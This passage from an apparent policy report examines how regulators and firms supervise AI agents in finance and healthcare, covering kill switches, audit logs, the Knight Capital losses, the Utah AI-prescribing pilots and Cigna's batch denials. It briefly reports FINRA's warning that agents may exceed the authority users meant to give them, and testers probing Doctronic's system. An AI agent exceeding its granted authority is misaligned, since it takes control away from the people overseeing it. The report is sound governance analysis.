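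Many of the tools that agents use may make changes that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi examined 536 tools, found that 203 of them change something, and provisionally labelled 115 of those irreversible. The labels are rough. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance, only about half the new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others shifted towards "harder to undo".

Undoing an action can also cause damage. Restoring yesterday's copy of a customer's file removes the agent's mistake but also anything a colleague has added since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, especially for effects outside the system. An undo button that skips such effects without warning would be worse than none, so *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that marks what the system cannot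 reverse before anyone presses the button.

### Logs and the later sample

The log should record what the agent proposed, which rule or score sorted it, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what happened in the end. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends chaining the entries, so that each contains a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters the refund record, the next entry's code will no longer match. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the supplier should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

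Reviewers can also use the log to check some of the 38,000 actions a day that no person saw. A 1% sample is 380 actions a day. Checking them at three minutes each takes 19 hours, which raises the team from 17 to 20. If 0.5% of the automatic actions are wrong, there are 190 errors a day and the sample will contain about two of them, which is enough to estimate the error rate over a few weeks. A fault that affects only 20 actions a day has about an 18% chance of appearing in any one day's sample. Sampling a fixed number of each type of action would make reviewers more likely to catch faults in rare but serious ones, such as disconnections.

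### How Spain turns Article 14 into design features

A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a feature for each ability Article 14 requires. Its examples are two imagined systems, one that proposes doses for an insulin pump and one that proposes amounts of aid for poor families. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA intends to update it as European standards develop.

| Ability under Article 14 | Feature AESIA recommends | In the two imagined systems |
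| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system and interpret its output | An interface in the language of each kind of user | Doctors see the effect of doses in medical terms, and technicians see the same information in technical terms |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes | The system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice and correct it |
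| Disregard or override the output | Human approval before the action, with a record of both the proposal and the final action | An official confirms or changes the amount before the family receives it |
| Stop the system | Immediate deactivation, with a continuity plan | Patients and families still get insulin and aid while the system is off |

AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because an error introduced in live use could take effect. Reid and colleagues instead recommend slipping known errors into the reviewers' ordinary queue. This is a better test, since people look harder when they know they are in an exercise, but the platform must then guarantee that a planted error cannot take effect if someone approves it.

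AESIA also usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the number of actions is high. This is practical in its two examples, where a doctor or official makes one decision per dose or family. If a human had to review every step of an agent's work, the electricity supplier would need its 334 reviewers. The recommendation makes more sense for the decision that affects a person, with limits and sampling for the steps before it.

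### What varies between industries

Every industry can use these parts, but how important each one is depends partly on how fast harm occurs. A wrong bill may sit unpaid for weeks, which leaves time to queue it for a second review. A vehicle or a trading program can do damage before anyone has read an alert, so people have to set its limits beforehand and it has to reach a safe state on its own.

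Which actions need a person's approval first depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm. An electricity supplier can check a sample of its agent's bills and correct most errors afterwards, but a person should approve each disconnection before it happens. The supplier can restore power within minutes, but by then food may have spoiled and a patient's equipment may have failed.

The choice of reviewer affects both cost and speed. A trained clerk can judge a refund, but a drug dose may need a doctor. If it does, a hundred hours of review a day takes 17 doctors away from patients. A hospital that cannot spare them will be tempted to use less qualified staff or review fewer cases.

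The number of agents one person can watch depends on how often they need help and whether they can wait for it. If 20 agents each need help for two minutes an hour, at random times, their requests add up to only 40 minutes of work, but two or more agents will need help at the same moment about 14% of the time. At least one of them then has to wait, which is acceptable for a billing agent but not for a driverless car stopped on a railway crossing.

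## How do banks, brokers and trading firms supervise agents?

Long before language models existed, trading firms were using programs that act faster than anyone can read. The firms stopped having people approve individual orders. Instead, software checks each order against limits, while people watch the overall activity and can stop it. Many people in finance now want to supervise language-model agents in much the same way, although a letter to a customer is harder to check than the price of a share.

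### Automated trading

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Software must check each order's price, value and volume against set limits before the order leaves the firm. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, it must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

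A person approves an individual order only if these checks have blocked it and the firm wants to send it anyway. The regulation allows this temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order before a designated person authorises it.

During trading hours, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the risk function or another independent control function. Independent monitoring is useful because a trader has little reason to stop an algorithm that is making money. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have "kill functionality", which the regulation defines as the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange to which it is connected.

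Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why firms need such controls. Knight was then one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August, it was using new software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders set it off. The function kept sending small orders without registering that it had already filled the customer's order. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

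That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one. Requiring a person to approve the 212 customer orders wouldn't have helped either, because nothing was wrong with them.

Knight had people watching, but they had to spot problems themselves using a tool that displayed the firm's positions. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight held positions worth more than $6.6 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in about a second. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read those messages.

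Knight's staff then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too. Halting the system first and finding the cause afterwards would have been much safer. Even if used quickly, though, a control that cancels unexecuted orders does not affect shares the firm has already bought.

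### How far the comparison goes

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of whether AI-driven markets pose any new risks compared with algorithmic trading. The consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities to advise on AI in British finance. One important difference, members noted, is that a traditional trading program gives the same output for the same input, while an AI system may not.

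Another difference is that software can check an order's price and quantity against limits, but a message that persuades a customer to cash in her pension has no equivalent number to check. A bank can cap the amount its agent may transfer out of the pension, but it cannot use a numerical limit to judge whether the advice was good.

Stopping an agent can also do more damage than cancelling orders. Some consortium members worried that a kill switch for a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system. While a trading firm that stops buying shares for an hour mostly harms itself, a bank that stops paying salaries for that long harms many people who had no part in the problem.

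### What American regulators ask of brokers and banks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, has a general supervision rule, Rule 3110, that requires each firm to maintain a system, with written procedures, for supervising its staff and business. The procedures must provide for a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The rule's supplementary material allows risk-based review, so the principal does not have to examine every transaction in detail.

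The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a FINRA executive who helps lead its generative AI work, describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. They range from agents that write software to ones that form trading strategies and execute the trades. The post creates no new requirements.

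FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which Ruppert summarises, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. The report suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do, but it leaves those decisions to the firms.

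Brokers probably struggle most with the fact that Rule 3110 was written for human employees. A broker's employee can lose her licence and can explain her actions to an investigator. An agent has no licence to lose, so the firm has to make a licensed person responsible for each of its actions. That principal may be asleep when the agent places a bad trade.

Banks got less guidance than brokers in 2026. On 17 April, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they would ask the public for information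 about banks' use of both.

Because of the exclusion, the guidance can cover only part of a single decision. Suppose an American bank's agent handles hardship requests like the one at the start of this report. The guidance covers the statistical model that estimates whether the customer will repay, but not the language model that reads her letter or a fixed rule that refuses anyone who has already had two delays. The bank could follow the guidance fully without ever testing whether its agent understands what customers write.

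Leaving agents out is defensible because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and an agent that reads letters and updates accounts doesn't fit that description well. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC promises that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Banks that use agents must still obey lending law and operate safely, but they have to work out for themselves how much testing and supervision that takes.

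### Britain's named managers

British regulators put more weight on who is responsible for an agent than on who approves its actions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the breach, even if it resulted from an agent's decision that the manager never saw.

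In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, applied this to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

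A survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA found that only 24% thoroughly understood the AI systems they got from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Managers at many firms would struggle to argue that relying on such assurances was a reasonable step.

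*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance published in July, describes how the manager's position may change and sets out five roles for people. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant decides after the AI has compared the options. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors results while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. With savings, for example, an approver would confirm each move to a better account, whereas an observer might just see a monthly statement of what the agent had moved.

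Mills expects many firms to move well along this spectrum by 2030, but few parts of finance to become fully autonomous. No firm that contributed asked to change the Senior Managers Regime, though many were considering how to keep complying with it as they automate. Mills agrees that the regime still applies but leaves firms and regulators to work out how. The review's recommendations do not bind the FCA.

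The FCA followed the review on 19 October with a guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice. The guide covers governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). It applies existing rules and adds none specific to AI. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Such uncertainty matters more in Britain than it might elsewhere, because a manager's career can depend on how "reasonable steps" is interpreted.

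### Doubts about the human in the loop

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 with British banks, global banks and insurers. Participants said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system as a whole may do. They also doubted that banks could keep validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs, because the newer models are too complex.

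The consortium's members had similar doubts. In February, they said that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member thought that errors could become harder to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual parts in real time rather than its results. In June, members said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month. They suggested more wargaming, in which staff simulate a crisis and test how the system handles unexpected data.

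These discussions are good evidence of what people in the industry think, but weak evidence that they are right. The firms at the roundtables would save money if they needed fewer reviewers. The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot tell which firm said what. The minutes contain no figures on how many errors human reviewers catch or miss.

Firms have been cautious in practice. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives more detail from the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered the survey's questions about agents, 80% had deployed some. Nearly half had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for trades,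 for payments or for approving outcomes for customers.

### A broker's platform in use

Suppose an American broker uses both limits and human review to supervise an agent that helps customers take cash out of their investments. A customer writes that she needs $8,000 by next Friday to repair her roof. The agent reads her account, asks which shares she wants to sell, prepares the order and, once the sale has gone through, sends the money to her bank.

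The broker lets the agent see only the account of the customer it is dealing with. The agent can sell ordinary shares and funds, but it can't buy anything, borrow against the account or change bank details. Its orders go through the same automatic price and size checks as orders from the broker's human traders. The agent also doesn't suggest which shares to sell, because that would probably count as a recommendation. American rules require recommendations to be in the customer's best interest, and the broker would rather have a licensed adviser make them.

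| Situation | What the platform does | Who looks at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sale under $50,000 | Sends the order once the customer confirms it | A principal, if it falls in the daily sample |
| Sale of more than half the account | Holds the order | A principal, before the sale |
| Customer mentions pressure from someone else | Holds the sale and the payment | A fraud specialist, who telephones her |
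| Price far from the market | Blocks the order | The trading desk |
| Wrong sales rise suddenly | Alerts staff, who can pause the agent | The risk desk |

If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and the platform holds 5% of them, staff have 100 requests to review before the agent can carry them out. At six minutes each, that is ten hours of work, or five hours each for two people. Reviewing a sample of another 100 completed requests doubles the work. The reviewers should read the conversation as well as the order, because a valid order may not be what the customer asked for.

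Suppose the agent misreads the request and sells 800 shares instead of 200, at $40 each, raising $32,000. The sale is below the $50,000 threshold and, if the customer is wealthy, less than half her account. She might notice the mistake on the confirmation screen, or she might confirm the sale without noticing. A better safeguard is to have her type the amount she needs into a box and let ordinary software reject any order that raises much more. The June consortium minutes call this separation between a language model's reasoning and a system's fixed actions an "execution boundary".

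The broker can also repair much of the damage. If a reviewer finds the mistake the next day, when the price is $41, the broker can buy back the 600 extra shares and pay the $600 difference itself. It may also have to compensate her for some tax. Money can repair many mistakes in finance, so reviewing actions afterwards is more useful here than in work where it cannot.

Any principal or member of the risk desk can pause the agent on suspicion alone. The pause cancels the agent's open orders but leaves the telephone desk running, so customers can still reach their money. It also produces a list of customers whose shares the agent has sold but whose cash it hasn't sent, since they may have bills due. The risk desk and the manager responsible for the agent must both agree to restart it, so that one person can't do so just because the queue is getting long.

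### When the customer brings the agent

A bank may also have to deal with its customers' agents, which it did not choose and cannot pause. The FCA reports that in a survey of more than 5,000 British bank customers for the Mills Review, 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. Such an agent might log in to a customer's account and move her savings whenever another bank offers a better rate.

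The bank can supervise a customer's agent only from its own side. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some institutions have already restricted outsiders' automated access to accounts. This precaution is understandable, but it also helps banks keep money that customers would otherwise move.

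The company that supplies the agent may need the FCA's permission to operate once its product moves money, arranges loans or makes investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Firms with permission must have named senior managers, so a named person would be accountable for the customer's agent as well as for the bank's.

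### A person at each decision, or limits and an answerable manager?

For now, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网. These firms have used automated execution for years, but they distinguish between letting software carry out a decision and letting it make one.

The best argument for having a person check each decision is that people can notice problems that no preset limit covers. A customer who empties her account to pay a "tax official" on the phone may stay within every threshold, but a clerk who reads her message might realise that she is talking to a fraudster. Some customers also have a legal right to a human review, for example after an automated credit refusal.

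Supporters of limits reply that this clerk rarely exists in practice. If she has forty seconds for each case, she will probably miss the fraudster too, and the firm will treat her approval as proof that it took care. They would rather test the system against known frauds, set limits that software enforces every time, and hold a senior manager responsible for the results. The threat of personal responsibility seems to affect firms. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that risk departments were approaching AI cautiously, partly so that they could demonstrate compliance, and that this could delay its introduction.

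But this alternative depends on firms testing and monitoring their systems. In the survey by the two British regulators, 94% of firms had policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. If a firm in the other half removed its reviewers, nobody would check individual decisions, and the firm would have no reliable way to learn about bad outcomes.

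The best form of supervision also depends on how soon a bad outcome becomes visible. Knight's losses were visible within minutes. If an agent talks a 45-year-old into an unsuitable pension, she may not find out for twenty years, and by then the responsible manager has probably retired. Limits and accountability for outcomes therefore seem the better protection for trades, refunds and routine payments, where mistakes show up quickly and the firm can compensate people. The case for review by a person with enough time to read the file is much stronger for pensions, mortgages and large withdrawals by vulnerable customers. Firms can afford this review because there are far fewer of these decisions.

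Neither approach addresses harm that agents at different firms cause together. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which trading programs that never communicated could still come to manipulate prices by reacting to one another. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that many agents responding to the same information could speed up withdrawals of deposits and swings in markets, even if each one worked as intended. Only someone who can see activity across firms could recognise a run on deposits, because the reviewer at each bank would see a series of sensible transfers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is still studying such behaviour in simulated markets.

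## How do hospitals, prescribers and health insurers supervise agents?

Health law usually requires a licensed person to approve each decision, whereas a licensed supervisor at an American broker may answer for thousands of trades that nobody approved individually. US states forbid practising medicine without a licence, and federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner. An agent can therefore read a patient's chart, choose a drug and fill in the form, but the prescription is only a draft until a doctor or another authorised prescriber signs it.

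Hospitals had a human in the loop before anyone wrote a law about AI. The licensing rules ensure that a person signs, but not that they have checked much.

### The sign-off queue

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare the prescriptions that patients take home. The agent compares the drugs a woman took before admission with those she received on the ward, and drafts a list for her pharmacy. The draft waits in a queue in the hospital's electronic record and goes to the pharmacy only after her doctor signs it.

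One morning the agent lists the blood thinner that the ward started but doesn't remove the one the patient took at home. Either drug looks normal alone, so a doctor who sees a finished list of eleven drugs could easily miss that she would be taking both and might bleed badly. The doctor is more likely to notice if the screen shows which drugs are new, which have stopped and why. Ordinary software should also block any list with two blood thinners from being sent, whoever has signed it. The queue should not have a button that signs every draft at once.

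The record should contain the agent's draft as well as the signed list, because the difference between them is the best evidence of what the doctor contributed. If doctors changed 6% of drafts in March and 1% in June, either the agent has improved or the doctors have stopped reading the drafts. A pharmacist could find out which by preparing a few dozen of the June lists from scratch and comparing them with the signed ones.

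Any doctor can reject an agent's draft medication list, but that protects only one patient. A pharmacist who sees the same duplicated drug three times in a morning needs the authority to pause the agent for the whole hospital without first convincing the department that bought it. While the agent is paused, doctors have to write the lists themselves, so the hospital must keep them in practice.

### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

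The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device, and many devices need its permission before anyone can sell them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, sets out how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

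1. The software does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, but does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

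To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and identify anything missing. A doctor cannot trace how a language model arrived at an antibiotic, but she can check the suggestion against the guideline it cites and the allergies in the chart, which seems to be the kind of review the FDA has in mind.

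The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its output. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart attack or stroke may qualify for lenient treatment, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a regulated device.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Under the 2022 version, software that offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software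 meets the other conditions. The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

The change on single recommendations is partly reasonable, because padding a list with bad alternatives helps nobody. But a doctor can accept a single recommendation without choosing between options, so doctors' independent review matters more under the new version than under the old one.

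The exemption relies on clinicians to check each recommendation instead of having the regulator check the product. But the fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do. A developer can supply good explanations and qualify even if doctors never read them, and the four conditions don't require the hospital to find out whether doctors read them.

An agent that acts by itself has a much weaker claim to the exemption, because no professional is there to exercise judgment. The FDA also treats software as a device if it gives medical recommendations directly to patients, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. In the EU, the AI Act's supervision rules will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

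### Utah lets the doctor step back

Utah is testing AI prescribing without a doctor approving each prescription. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time if the agency responsible for the rule also signs off. For the first prescribing pilot, the state made exceptions to several laws, including those on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

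The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) announced that pilot on 6 January as the first of its kind in the country. It lets a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the patient proves her identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about her medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If nothing looks wrong, the chatbot can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

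A newer pilot goes further by letting the AI choose the first treatment. Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get acne prescriptions through an app from Nolla Health. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the system chooses from a fixed set of treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne.

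Both pilots loosen supervision in stages.

| What the doctor does | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 in each group of medications | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 | About the next 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | About 10% | A weekly sample |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) quotes a company post saying that doctors review second-stage cases at least weekly and then 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. According to the post, two doctors also independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions.

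Both companies must meet benchmarks to move to the next stage. Nolla must reach 95% agreement with the doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot start before 28 December. The Utah office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that missing a benchmark "stops the advance" and that companies must treat an escalation as a success. The rule on escalation is a good one, because a company that wants to show how much its system can do alone has a reason to escalate less.

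The only results so far come from an update the state posted on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page after about three months. A doctor was still authorising every renewal, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's system and its doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

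These results show no known serious harm from an AI backed up by a doctor, but they don't show how patients would fare without the doctor. They come largely from the company's own reports, though the office says it verifies the key figures.

### What a hundred patients can show

Suppose Nolla makes no serious error with its first 100 patients. If the cases are independent and the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% when *p* is 1% and just under 5% when *p* is 3%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 patients would suffer about 300 serious errors.

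The upper limit on the rate of serious errors is approximately three divided by the number of clean cases. This gives about 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.6% for 500. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean cases.

Even the 3% figure could understate the AI's error rate if the state counts adverse events instead of errors. In the first stage, a doctor who notices a dangerous prescription stops it before it harms the patient, so no adverse event is recorded. The rate at which doctors agree with the system is more informative about the AI, but 100 patients are too few to measure it precisely. If doctors agreed in 95 cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

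Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality. Two good dermatologists may prefer different creams, so some disagreements are harmless. And a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept it too readily, as experiments with radiologists suggest. Nolla could get a better measure by having doctors choose a treatment based on the photographs before they see the AI's choice.

The company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If those cases resemble the patients who now use the app, they are much stronger evidence than the first 100 will be. But the seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number, which would be 400 in 10,000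 cases at a rate of 4%.

The calculation also assumes that errors in different cases are independent, which is doubtful for software. If the system misreads inflamed skin on darker faces, it will probably do so repeatedly. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the system makes no errors on them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as about 26%. The first stage may also be too short, since it can end after four weeks and acne treatments often take two or three months to work.

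For acne, these gaps may be tolerable. A wrong cream usually causes irritation or does nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The Utah office says it requires more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Its earlier rule for Doctronic did not fit that principle well. The company could advance after 250 renewals in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the roughly 190 drugs on its original list. Safe renewals of blood-pressure drugs would have shown very little about the safety of renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The office later required 250 renewals in each group of medications and removed flecainide from the list.

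### Whose name is on the prescription, and who can stop the system

Utah keeps a doctor's name on every prescription. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will still be the listed prescriber in later phases, when the AI decides alone. That doctor will then be accountable for decisions they did not make. If the doctor alone bore the blame, they would be a moral crumple zone. The state reduces that risk by requiring companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Its agreement with Nolla (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service.

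A pharmacist can refer any renewal to one of the company's doctors. The state office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but Utah's Medical Licensing Board cannot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board challenged the Doctronic pilot and argued that it was better placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The office declined to suspend the pilot. It found that the system was operating safely and noted that licensed doctors were overseeing the current phase.

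The office's answer was fair for that phase, but it is a weak argument for moving to the next, in which doctors no longer approve renewals beforehand. The office is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public. It has since met with the board about its concerns, and the board now has a working group that comments on proposals.

Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. FDA guidance suggests that the system is a device, because it analyses photographs for a medical purpose, which fails the first condition of the exemption even while doctors approve every prescription. Doctronic's status could change between stages, because software that recommends a renewal to a doctor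 might qualify for the exemption, but software that renews prescriptions without one is unlikely to.

### Signing a denial: the Cigna case

A health insurer's agent can wrongly deny payment for a treatment by deciding that it is not medically necessary, though the agent doesn't choose the treatment itself. Even before AI became an issue, many American insurers had to have a doctor make or review such denials.

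In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. A system called PXDX checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If it found a mismatch, the claim went to a company doctor, who could deny it without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor described submitting denials in batches of fifty. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

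At that speed, all 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the signature showed only that a licensed person had pressed a button. Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients had already been treated before the review. The denials therefore did not directly stop anyone's care, but they could still harm patients by leaving them with the bill.

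Appeals are a poor safeguard against wrongful denials. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the denials of advance approval that private Medicare plans issued in 2023, and that the plans overturned nearly 82% of the denials that were appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 82% figure can't be applied to all denials, but some of the denials that nobody appealed were very likely wrong too.

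### Laws that reserve the refusal for a clinician

California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so it applies even if an insurer calls its system a sorting tool. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The ban on delay matters for agents because an agent that keeps asking for more documents can keep a patient from treatment without ever refusing it.

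Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover about half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. Under federal rules, a doctor or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a case before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. In 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare clarified that plans may use algorithms to assist, but must base each decision on the individual patient. If software predicts from similar patients that a woman will need 17 days in a nursing home, the plan cannot stop paying on day 18 for that reason alone. Someone must first assess her condition, including whether she can walk.

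Under these laws, an insurer's agent can approve a knee scan within seconds but must send any proposed refusal to a clinician. This is sensible because patients rarely need protection from an approval. It also means the insurer pays for supervision only when it wants to refuse a request, which gives it a reason either to approve more requests or to review refusals faster.

Suppose the agent recommends 500 refusals a day. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each file, the insurer needs 14 doctors who each review for six hours a day. At Cigna's pace, one doctor could finish all 500 in ten minutes.

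Neither California nor the federal rules set a minimum time per case. A doctor could easily evade a minimum by leaving the file open and doing something else. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 instead requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law describes the duty well, but a regulator still needs evidence of what the doctor did. The insurer's record should therefore show which documents she opened and how often she disagreed with the agent, as well as her name and the reason she gave.

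Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the tool without being penalized. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set its staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the tool did not make coverage decisions. That may have been formally true, but an employee with such a target has little freedom to conclude that a patient needs another week. WISeR, a federal pilot that began in six states in January 2026, has a related weakness because it pays technology companies a share of the money Medicare saves when they review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must decide each refusal, but that clinician works for a company that earns more when requests are refused.

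State law also leaves out many patients. Most Americans with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. SB 1120 may not apply when an agent refuses a scan for a Californian in such a plan, even if the insurer running the agent and the doctor signing the refusal are the same as for patients the law covers.

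## How are driverless vehicles supervised from a distance?

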